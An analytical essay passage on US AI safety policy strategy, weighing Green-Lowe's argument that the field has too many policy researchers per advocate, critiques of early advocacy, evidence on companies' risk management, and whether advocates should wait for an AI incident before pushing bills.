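Green-Lowe thinks the field has far too many researchers for the number of people who talk to legislators. In 2025 he estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on governing AI in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, based on organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages. He left out technical safety researchers and the ten staff of CAIP, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon. If each researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half a professional's effectiveness, the ratio is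 still almost 3 to 1. He did not publish his list, so others can't easily check how he classified people.

He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive but five are little use to a single carpenter. If a field's influence is its number of advocates multiplied by how effective each one is, and doubling the researchers at most doubles that effectiveness, then the best division of staff never has more researchers than advocates. Having 3.6 researchers per advocate would be best only if doubling the researchers made each advocate about twelve times as effective. The argument is weak where it assumes that research works only through advocates, because METR's findings reached senators directly.

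Green-Lowe also denies that early advocacy does much harm. He argues that companies will fight a serious bill whenever someone introduces it, so an early bill reveals opposition without creating it. He accepts that rude or clueless advocates can do damage, and that relying on one party can backfire. To prevent this, he proposes training each person for about four hours and endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. Many early bills would fail that second test, so his claim is more modest than it first sounds. Even if opposition is inevitable, a first fight may leave opponents better organised for the second. Green-Lowe knew advocacy well from running CAIP, but he was also defending the kind of work that funders had declined to support.

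One reader objected that technical research was a better bet than trying to outlobby an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars, since companies would adopt any cheap method of making AI safe. Green-Lowe answered that he was criticising only the balance between policy research and advocacy, and the reader then agreed. Another reader warned that strict rules could push investment abroad even if no American company moved. Green-Lowe would accept some loss of American influence in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

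Shortly before the break-in, the head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI argued more broadly that the main obstacle is political will, not missing research. The think tank searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that about 7% raised something like loss of control and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or permanent disempowerment. Companies also neglect safeguards that already exist. The ratings group SaferAI gave the best company 35% for its risk management, but a company that copied every rival's best practice would score 59%. No company has earned the remaining 41 points, and some of those may still require research. When a commenter doubted that today's best practices would be enough, the think tank's head replied that they were meant for current and near-term risks, and that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe.

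The same writer argued against waiting for a disaster to persuade people, because officials will act on an incident only if they already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. When Anthropic announced Mythos, some officials asked the writer whether it was just hype. Hawley and others took the break-in seriously within weeks, which is a stronger reaction than this argument would imply. But the haste and gaps of the Kill Switch Act support the writer's point that officials need to know what to do next.

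### The case for waiting for an incident

People who would rather wait can reply that the break-in did more for their cause in two months than campaigners had done in years. It made catastrophe believable to conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some of them may have cared only about a data centre near their home.

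After an incident, a group that has not yet lost can bring legislators a bill with no history. If a group lost earlier, legislators may connect its bill with the losing side, or may have already explained publicly why they oppose it. Having no history is an advantage, but an incident also helps groups that lost. It favours waiting only if the earlier defeat keeps those groups from benefiting.

So far there is little sign of that. Fei-Fei Li used the phrase "kill switch" to attack SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later members of both parties were using it to promote their own bills. In Utah, Doug Fiefia beat a sitting state senator 69.5% to 30.5% in the June 2026 Republican primary, a few months after his AI bill died, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill's failure evidently did not ruin him, though the result does not show that voters liked the bill.

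Waiting for an incident also means depending on one alarming enough to change minds but mild enough to leave time to pass a law. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and told the senators that "next time, we may not be so lucky".

The elections created another opportunity to legislate. From January, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but with 56 Senate seats they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Senators disagree, though not along party lines, about whether slowing down would let China take the lead. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with Moran as one of its leaders. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to find out why and advise Congress on how to respond. Advocates with a bill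 ready could then take it to the caucus in the first days after an incident, before anyone rushes out a bill that fails to address the cause.
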